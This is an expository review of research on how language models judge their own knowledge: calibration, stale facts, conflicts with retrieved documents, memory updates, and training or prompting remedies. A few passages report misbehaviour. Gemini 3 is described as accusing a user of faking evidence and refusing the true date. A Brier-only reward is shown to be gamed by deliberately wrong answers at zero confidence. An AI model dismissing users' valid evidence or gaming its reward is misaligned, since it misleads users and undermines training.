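A calibrated model's average predicted chance of success would match its true success rate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, compared these two figures on 1,140 programming tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

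Failing at tasks did not fully correct the models' estimates. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming tasks in turn, with $1 to win or lose on each. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and kept the results of earlier attempts in the prompt. By the ninth offer, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, but its stated probabilities of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. The researchers interpret this as a dislike of risk.

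Stated probabilities may not be consistent with one another. If a question has four options and exactly one is right, the probabilities of the options should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found average totals between 198% and 315%, depending on how confidence was measured, when the conversation presented the answers as the model's own. When the answers appeared to come from the user, the totals were between 135% and 243%. The error rate implied by these probabilities would therefore depend on who seemed to have given the answer.

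Models also differ in how much confidence they usually state. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging authorship and found that their average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 had the highest average and rarely stated a figure far from it. A stated confidence level was much more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was right. Judging authorship is unlike answering ordinary factual questions, but the result illustrates how a model's average confidence could reflect its habits more than its accuracy.

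Claims to know a fact have a similar weakness. The two small Qwen models in the financial test by Qian and colleagues kept claiming knowledge until 2024, although their accuracy was close to chance throughout. Counting these claims would misrepresent how their knowledge had aged.

### A correct rate from incorrect decisions

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, June 2026) contains an unusually clear example of errors that cancel out. The researchers trained small open models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. To establish what a model could do, they let it attempt each problem five times, and they counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right.

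One version of Qwen3-4B was trained on decisions and on explanations written by a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these two rates are nearly equal, only 79.0% of its decisions were right.

| | Model could solve it | Model could not solve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to solve | 71.6% | 10.8% | 82.4% |
| Chose to delegate | 10.2% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
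| Total | 81.8% | 18.2% | 100% |

The model was overconfident on 10.8% of the problems and underconfident on 10.2%, so the errors almost cancelled out. It could have solved more than half of the problems it delegated. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right.

A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, made the right choice 87.8% of the time. The researchers retested every version after training, because training could change the ability the model was supposed to judge. Models trained on labels without explanations kept on average only about 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged.

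The overall rates became less accurate on an unfamiliar subject. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B chose to attempt all of 722 programming problems and solved 56% on a single try. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems reduced this overestimate but did not remove it, as the model then chose to attempt 83% and solved 58%.

### The model's own rate or that of models in general

A model may estimate correctly by using general knowledge about AI models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and compared each model's predictions with its measured rates across different subjects or situations.

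The average correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so the models' predictions about themselves evidently contained little that was specific to them.

One of the nine evaluations measured capability in different subjects. For models that saw the questions, the correlation between their predictions and their actual results was 0.43, while the correlation between their results and those of other models was 0.83. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so little in each model's results was specific to that model. Correlation measures how well a model can tell which of its rates are higher and which are lower, but not whether its estimates are right on average.

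Other evidence is mixed. In further tests on models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, Xiao and colleagues again found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness. Yang and colleagues did find an advantage on the programming problems. Each trained model's decisions followed its own success more closely than the success of OLMoE, an unrelated model. The correlation with the model's own success was between 0.22 and 0.32 after they accounted for OLMoE's success rate, while the correlation with OLMoE's success was below 0.10 after they accounted for the model's own.

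A model with a good sense of how often facts change could estimate quite well what share of its beliefs are out of date, if someone told it today's date and its training cutoff. Rates of change, such as how often companies replace their directors, are the same for every model. Only the accuracy at the end of training and the time since then differ between models.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have asked a model what share of its beliefs is out of date and then checked its answer. The studies of total scores use questions whose answers do not change during the test, or tasks such as programming, and the studies of changing facts ask about one fact at a time.

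Such a test would need a fixed list of questions, with the correct answers at the model's cutoff and today. Researchers could then count how many of the model's closed-book answers were right at the cutoff but are wrong now, and how many were already wrong at the cutoff. The model would estimate both numbers before seeing any evidence.

Changing the date in the prompt would help show where the estimate comes from. A model that accounts for elapsed time should expect more of its beliefs to be out of date when told that two years have passed than when told six months have. Researchers could also ask it to make the same estimate for another model with an earlier cutoff. If it gave the same percentage in every case, a correct answer in one of them would be a coincidence.

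## Does a model notice when new evidence contradicts it?

Most of the tests so far were closed-book. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software adds web pages, documents or notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. A model that learned the town pool closes at 9 pm may then read on the council's website that it now closes at 7 pm.

The model can still fail to use this information correctly in several ways. It may not notice that the page disagrees with what it learned. It may notice but rely on the wrong source, since a page can be older than the training text. Or it may give the right closing time when asked for it, but then suggest an 8 pm swim when asked to plan the user's evening. Many experiments measure only the final answer, so they don't show which of these failures occurred.

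### Two opposite errors

A model can keep a false belief despite good evidence, or give up a true belief because of bad evidence. A test that covers only one of these errors is misleading. Suppose web pages contradict a model's answers about 100 pools, and the model is right in 50 cases and the page is right in the other 50. If the model always accepts the page, it will get a perfect score on a test that includes only the second 50, even though it would give up 50 correct answers in the first group.

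| Rule | False beliefs kept | True beliefs given up | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the original answer | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Always follow the page | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Toss a coin | about 25 of 50 | about 25 of 50 | about 50% |

The test needs both wrong and correct pages. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score without judging any evidence, by ignoring every page if all were wrong or accepting every page if all were correct.

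*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested both errors on six models that have long been superseded. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each model answered first without a document and then with one. Some documents were genuine. In others, the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one that ranged from slightly off to absurd. The table shows some of the results. Overall accuracy gives the two kinds of case equal weight.

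| Model | Kept a wrong answer when the document was right | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4% | 31% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% | 62% |
| Llama 3 | 4% | 53% | 50% |

All four models accepted most corrections from genuine documents, so a test with only those documents would have made them look nearly equal. They differed much more in how often a false document misled them. GPT-4o, one of the best models of its time, gave up a correct answer in 61% of the cases where the document was false.

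These figures don't show how often search misleads a model in ordinary use, because false documents were far more common in the test than in real search results. The prompt also told the models to use the document to answer the question. When the researchers asked a GPT-4 model to use its own judgement as well, it followed the documents less often.

### How confidence affects which source wins

Ideally, a model would follow a document more readily when it is less sure of its own answer. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability $c$ and the document with probability $d$, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree and exactly one is right, the probability that it is the document is

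$$\frac{d\,(1-c)}{d\,(1-c) + c\,(1-d)},$$

which is above 50% exactly when $d > c$. With a document that is 90% reliable, a model that is 60% sure of its own answer should give the document an 86% chance of being right. A model that is 99% sure should give it only 8%.

Wu and colleagues found that models were less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their original answer, as they should be, but the effect was modest. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in the original answer. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and subject. A slope of −0.45 means that a model was 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document for every 10-point rise in its confidence.

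The plausibility of the document also mattered. GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation; the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the genuine document and 45 mg from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document said 3 mg or 300 mg.

The researchers tried to improve these choices by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and keeping the answer whose confidence ranked higher on its own scale. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 62% to 75%. The model followed wrong documents about a third as often as before, but rejected correct ones about four times as often.

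Using confidence in this way is risky when facts change. A model may assign 99% probability to the pool closing at 9 pm because every page in its training text gave that time. If there is a 40% chance that the hours have changed since, $c$ should be only about 0.59, and the model should favour the website. But as the tests of changed facts showed, ordinary confidence measures barely reflect the chance that a fact has changed.

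### When the document is out of date

Real documents can mislead a model even if everything in them was true when they were written. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, September 2026) tested this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

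The researchers counted only the questions that each model answered correctly without a document. They gave the model one outdated document and measured how often it no longer gave the correct answer. In the main experiment, they instructed the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
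| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers in a separate test.

Much of this may be obedience, because the prompt told the models to follow the document. The results without that instruction are more informative. When the prompt gave only the document and its year, Qwen2.5 7B lost 37% of its correct medical answers and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30%. With the instruction, they lost 75% and 66% on the same questions.

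When six models received the current medical document with the same instruction, they also corrected between 97% and 100% of their errors. Llama 3.1 70B followed nearly every medical document, whether current or outdated. It corrected all 23 of its wrong answers when the document was current and abandoned 91% of its right ones when the document was outdated.

### Whether dates help

Current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might treat them differently for reasons unrelated to time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, on 50 reversals, that kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question. They used one date before an official source replaced the old recommendation and one date after. A model that takes the date into account should give the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second.

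The rate at which each model gave the old answer differed by only 4 to 14 percentage points between the two dates when the prompt gave the dates alone. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, the difference rose to between 94 and 100 points for the 70B and 72B models, but only to between 18 and 42 points for the two small models.

The large models can evidently compare two dates and act on the result, but accepting old advice when they had only the dates wasn't necessarily an oversight. Old advice often remains valid, so a document's 2015 date alone doesn't suggest that its recommendation has changed. To reject the recommendation, a model needs information about the reversal, either from its training or from another source.

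A further test measured whether models recognise outdated recommendations, separately from whether they follow them. The researchers showed Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each recommendation from the 87 medical reversals and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. The Llama model labelled all the outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, its "superseded" label has an AUROC of about 0.78. The Qwen model usually labelled the outdated recommendations uncertain. Both models sometimes followed a document they had labelled superseded or uncertain, so flagging a possible problem did not reliably affect their answers.

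### When the correction is also in the prompt

A search can return both the old and new versions of a fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues studied this case in October 2026 with a list of 455 numbered statements, some of which replace earlier ones. In the prompt, they told the model that higher-numbered statements were newer and that it should use only the list, even if the list contradicted ordinary knowledge.

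For each of 74 questions whose answer had changed, the researchers prepared two sets of four statements. One set contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Qwen2.5 7B answered all 74 questions correctly with the first set but only 33 (45%) with the second. The newer Qwen3 14B answered all 74 correctly with the first set and 65 (88%) with the second. In all 50 cases where a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it gave the outdated answer.

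Retrieving more text did not help either. Qwen2.5 7B answered 45 of 100 questions correctly when it received about four statements per question, but only 32 when it received about 34 statements, even though the current statement was always among them.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of age, because many of the "updates" are deliberately false. One early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may have ignored the order of the statements, or it may have favoured the one that agrees with its training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names. Still, both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the list didn't mention Beaumarchais. Their training did not stop them from accepting a false statement, but it may have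 led them to choose the true one when the list included both.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

Assistants that keep notes on their users face a similar problem. A user may say in March that she cycles to work and in June that she has broken her leg. Nobody has told the assistant to delete the note about cycling, but it should no longer recommend a bike route for tomorrow.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, published a benchmark of 400 such scenarios in May 2026. In half of them the new information concerns the same matter as the old, for instance when a user from Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half it concerns something else that affects the old information, as with the broken leg. The researchers hid both statements in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked about each scenario in three ways:

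- The direct question asks whether the old information still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- The misleading request assumes that it does, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- The ordinary request mentions neither fact, for example by asking for help with this week's commute.

A second model judged whether each reply took the change into account, and it agreed with human judges about 96% of the time. The table averages results across the two kinds of scenario.

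| System | Direct question | Misleading request | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem, a memory tool | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing systems, 55.2%. It recognised most changes when asked about them directly, but usually went along with requests that assumed the old situation. The researchers put each question to the model separately, so it didn't have its answer to the direct question in context when it responded to the request.

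LightMem's records show that, on the misleading requests, it usually failed after retrieving the new information. It retrieved that information for 77.5% of these requests, but the reply was still wrong in 99% of those cases. Of the conflicting old notes it found when new information arrived, it marked only 3.3% as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem, a prototype that checks older notes whenever new information arrives and labels those that are no longer true. With the same small model, GPT-4o mini, it scored 68% overall and 77% on the misleading requests, but only 38% on ordinary requests, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Labelling the notes correctly apparently helped much more with rejecting false assumptions than with using new information unprompted.

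Some of the benchmark's inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during constant dry heat, and the correct inference is supposed to be that the user has moved away. But the user might just be travelling, so a careful assistant could reasonably keep the note about Portland and ask whether they have moved. Such cases may make the scores somewhat too low, but they can hardly explain the failures in the scenarios about broken legs and new flats.

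### When a model rejects good evidence

Most of the failures so far have involved accepting too much, but a model can also reject correct evidence. In a well-known case from November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. It accused him of tricking it with fake images and fabricated search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. Once it could search for itself, it accepted the date and apologised.

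The press reports all go back to one post by Karpathy, which The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes, so they show what happened in one conversation but not how often it happens. Other users saw similar behaviour. In April 2025, a user of the previous model reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) that the model had dismissed dates in 2025 as a probable fault in the computer's clock.

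The post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026) gives several examples from Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its visible reasoning had described genuine news reports from 2026 as likely satire or an alternate reality. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted effort.

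In both cases the model noticed the conflict. In Karpathy's conversation it then reached the wrong conclusion. In the later examples its answers were usually right, but its reasoning treated the evidence as fictional, so a test that marked only the answers would have missed the problem.

The rejections would make more sense if Gemini, like the models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, placed the present near the end of its training data. If it were still 2024, a news report from 2025 would have to be fake. The mistake would then be in the assumed date, and better evidence about any single event might not correct it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the supplied text contradicts real-world facts. This protects users from false documents but does harm when the world has changed.

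### How much evidence a belief is worth

Even when two models give the same answer with the same confidence, they may respond differently to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, investigated this in November 2026 with coin tosses, for which the correct response is known exactly. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses expects heads next with probability

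$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both put the estimated chance of heads at 50%. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%, because the second rests on more evidence. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that estimate is equivalent to.

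They gave models earlier tosses with different shares of heads, $\pi$, followed by $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads. They then fitted

$$p_{\text{new}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad \text{weight} = m\,\frac{a}{S},$$

where $a$ shows how much the old evidence still counts and $S$ how much the new evidence does. If 16 new tosses give $a = 0.5$ and $S = 0.4$, the old belief is worth 20 observations.

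Some prompts listed 64 earlier tosses in full, while others gave only the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would give the tosses a weight of 64 in both cases. The table shows the weights for four of the nine open models tested. The prompts asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads is on the next toss, and this choice should not affect the weight either.

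| Model | Next 100 tosses, full list | Next 100 tosses, totals only | Next toss, full list | Next toss, totals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted the same 64 tosses as 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were listed and as 9 to 151 when they were given as totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers propose that a model does not keep track of how much evidence supports its answer, but estimates it again each time from the text it is given. Consistent with this, when three of the models reasoned in writing and noted the totals first, they weighted both formats as 58 to 67 observations. Of three commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both formats a weight near 64,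 while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% as much weight as the list. Hidden reasoning may have contributed to these results.

This matters for assistants that replace long conversations with short notes, because a note can preserve an answer but change how easily later evidence overturns it. It also means that a model that is calibrated now may still change its answers too readily, or not readily enough, when new evidence contradicts them.

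These experiments cover only coin tosses described in the prompt. A model can't reread the evidence for a fact it learned in training as it can reread those tosses, and how much weight it gives the fact may depend on other things, such as how often the fact appeared in the training text.

### Learning from repeated contradictions

A person who turns out to be wrong about one pool after another should become less sure about the remaining ones. Suppose a model expects 5% of its closing times to be wrong, and this estimate is worth 20 observations. If a search then contradicts 12 of the first 20 times it checks, and the search results are reliable, the estimate for the rest should rise to

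$$\frac{1 + 12}{20 + 20} = 32.5\%.$$

If the original 5% estimate carried as much weight as 200 observations, the same contradictions would raise it only to $(10+12)/(200+20)$, or 10%. If the search results were less reliable, the model would also have to allow for the chance that some pages were wrong.

None of these studies shows a model revising its general trust in its own knowledge in this way, and there seems to be no published test of it. The studies measure whether a model changes the answer that the evidence contradicts, or another answer that depends on that evidence. The closest is the programming experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which models stayed overconfident after repeated failures, but it concerned ability rather than factual knowledge. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a model can predict how much new evidence would change its answer.

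Researchers could run a fairly simple test by having a model look up 20 facts. The results would contradict most of its answers in one version of the test and confirm them in another. The researchers would then ask how confident the model is about related facts it hasn't checked. If it has found that 12 swimming pools changed their hours, its confidence should fall for other opening hours but hardly at all for birthplaces. If it fell equally for both, the model might only have adopted a more cautious tone. Any real change would last only as long as the contradictions stayed in the prompt or the model's notes.

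## Can training and outside checks make self-assessment more reliable?

Some remedies rely on information a model already has, by training it to report its confidence honestly or by getting it to decline when it is unsure. These can reduce guesses and invented answers, which often come with some sign of uncertainty. Stale beliefs and errors learned from bad sources may show no such sign, and then only new information can expose them.

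### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a model can always claim to be certain without lowering its score. A developer can add a penalty for badly judged confidence, but not every penalty encourages the model to report its confidence honestly.

Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model reports a confidence of $q$. The Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

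$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so the average penalty is lowest when the model reports the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. It would give an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the model would lower its penalty by exaggerating its confidence.

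A proper scoring rule rewards a model for making honest use of the information it has, but does not give it any new information. If the model cannot distinguish its outdated beliefs from its current ones, the best it can do is report its average accuracy for all of them.

The Brier penalty also has a loophole if it is the only reward. A model can avoid it completely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by combining the penalty with the usual point for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its average are

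$$R = y - (q-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, reporting that probability honestly earns $p^2$ on average. This reward grows with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. A model trained on the Brier penalty alone was perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy fell to zero.

In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The next table compares this model with the same model trained only for correctness. The last two rows average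 the results from six sets of questions unlike those in training, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness only | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | RLCR | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | Correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
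| SimpleQA | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions. On a SimpleQA question about who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both models invented a name, but the model trained only for correctness reported 100% confidence and the RLCR model reported 25%. The RLCR model was still very overconfident on SimpleQA as a whole, and on unfamiliar questions it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

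The RLCR model was, however, worse calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions that both models got about 91% right. Its ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the other model. The other model always reported 85% to 100% confidence, which happened to match its accuracy there, but its AUROC was only 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the RLCR model.

With the uncertainty analysis, replies to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens instead of 92. Without it, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Another version, trained on mathematics after briefly imitating examples, was better calibrated but less accurate on unfamiliar questions, at 44% compared with 51% for RLCR without that phase. It often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 50%.

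Like the training for P(IK), these rewards depend on an answer key, so an outdated key encourages high confidence in outdated beliefs. A current key would fix this, and the model might learn to be less sure of opening hours in general. But if the key were always six months newer than the model's knowledge, the model would learn to lower its confidence by an amount that suits a six-month gap, which would be too little two years later. On unfamiliar questions, trained confidence may also depend more on how consistent the model's answers are than on how accurate they are, as Yax and colleagues found.

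### Stating what a wrong answer costs

One can also run the calculation by Kalai and colleagues in reverse, from the penalty to the confidence threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining earns 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. If declining earns $g$ points instead, the threshold rises to $(c+g)/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the number of points a wrong answer loses.

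*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models act on such payoffs when a prompt states them, without further training. The prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one, and gives 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering scores better on average only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right. It also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined, the researchers made it guess to see whether declining had avoided an error.

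The table shows results on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered, then the percentage of those answers that were wrong. For the third method, the researchers kept as many answers as I-CALM gave, choosing those with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | Plain question | Told it may say "I don't know" | Highest stated confidence | I-CALM |
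|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97 / 53 | 29 / 22 | 56 / 32 | 56 / 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 / 44 | 70 / 33 | 71 / 33 | 71 / 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 / 68 | 0.2 / 12 | 45 / 57 | 45 / 52 |

I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52 to 20 per 100 questions, but the model also withheld 19% of the answers it would have got right. Telling a model only that it could decline had unpredictable effects. Llama, for example, then answered almost nothing. Sorting answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini but worse for the other two models.

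The models did not really follow the payoffs. A model with calibrated confidence that answers only when it is at least 70% confident should get at most 30% of its answers wrong, and all three models exceeded this. In a separate test of extreme payoffs, 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when the penalty for an error was 1 point and 43% when it was 100, although the confidence threshold should have risen from 70% to 99.4%. The reward for declining had more effect. But even when declining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so the model should always have declined, it still gave 68% of the correct answers it had. The prompt seems to have made it more cautious in general without making it weigh the stakes of each answer.

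### Guarantees based on past questions

Conformal abstention doesn't rely on the model to apply a threshold. It uses a sample of questions with known answers to set one and to calculate how often the answers above it should be right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Give the model $n$ questions with known answers, and compute an uncertainty score for each reply, for example its perplexity.
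2. Choose the share $s$ of questions that the model should answer, and set the cutoff so that this share of the scores falls below it.
3. Find the share $k$ of the right answers that also fall below the cutoff.

If $a$ is the model's accuracy on the sample, then for a new question

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\geq\; \frac{k}{s + \frac{1}{n+1}}\; a.$$

Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and a cutoff limits it to answering 500 questions, including 450 of the 600 it gets right. Then $k$ is about 0.75, and the bound is about 0.75/0.501 × 0.6, or 90%. The calculation uses the model's accuracy on the sample in place of its true accuracy, so the bound can be too high if the sample is small.

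This is useful only if the uncertainty score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The researchers based their score on how strongly the layers that are thought to store facts changed the model's internal representation of the question and answer. Across six datasets, its AUROC for Gemma 3 4B was 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. When the model used this score to decide which questions to decline, 75% of the answers it gave were right on average, more than with any other method tested, though that accuracy isn't guaranteed. The score also needs many labelled questions. The researchers used 80% of each dataset to build it and another 10% to set the cutoff.

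The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the sample, which means roughly that it could just as well have been one of the sample questions. This assumption can fail over time even if people keep asking the same questions. Suppose 100 of the 450 right answers in the example become outdated within a year. The model's scores stay the same, so it still answers 500 questions, but only 350 of its answers are now right, which is 70% instead of the guaranteed 90%.

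Resetting the cutoff with current answers would reveal the drop in accuracy but might not reverse it. If the scores don't separate changed facts from unchanged ones, a stricter cutoff removes both in equal proportion. Even removing all 50 answers that were wrong from the start would raise accuracy only to 350 out of 450, or 78%. Xu and colleagues tested the method on fixed datasets, where this problem doesn't arise.

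### When to look something up

A search can correct errors that the model cannot detect. But searching for everything takes time and money, and a bad page can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A system might instead search when the model's confidence is low or when the fact is likely to have changed. To estimate how likely a fact is to have changed, the system could use a classifier that identifies questions whose answers change, or predicted durations like those of Zhang and Choi. It could also use the probe of Elbadry and colleagues, if the probe proves to detect more than the year and the kind of fact.

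The following invented beliefs are all out of date. Under the first rule, the model searches when its confidence is below 70%, and under the second, when the chance of a change is above 30%.

| Outdated belief | Model's confidence | Estimated chance of a change | Search on low confidence | Search on likely change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing time of a well-known pool | 95% | 60% | Misses it | Finds it |
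| Coach of an obscure club | 40% | 50% | Finds it | Finds it |
| Owner of a little-known family firm | 40% | 5% | Finds it | Misses it |
| Legal rule that had stood for 40 years | 98% | 2% | Misses it | Misses it |

Searching only when confidence is low misses the stale beliefs that a model has learned best. Searching only when a fact is likely to have changed misses facts that rarely change but did, as well as errors with other causes, such as an invented birthday. Zhang and Choi's adjusted confidence combines the two rules by accounting for the chance of a change. For these beliefs it is 38%, 20%, 38% and 96%, so a system that searched whenever adjusted confidence was below 70% would find the first three errors. It would still miss the legal rule, which only a routine check or a chance encounter with the news could reveal. These numbers are only illustrative, and there seems to be no published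 comparison of the two rules on the same stale beliefs.

### Spending a limited budget on checks

In September 2026, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, studied how to divide a limited number of checks among many facts that could be out of date. Their system manages written notes that an AI agent receives before starting work. All the notes are true at first, but the world then changes without notice. If facts change at rate $\lambda$ and change back at rate $\mu$, the probability $q$ that a note is out of date after a further time $\Delta$ is

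$$q(t+\Delta) = q_\infty + \bigl(q(t) - q_\infty\bigr)\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

When a check confirms the note, $q$, the probability that the note is wrong, falls to near zero and then rises back towards its long-run level $q_\infty$. For a pool that switches between two closing times once a year on average, $q_\infty$ is 50%, and $q$ reaches 43% a year after a check.

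The likeliest error is not always the one most worth checking. If using an outdated note costs $\ell$ and leaving a true one unused forgoes a gain of $g$, the value of checking it is

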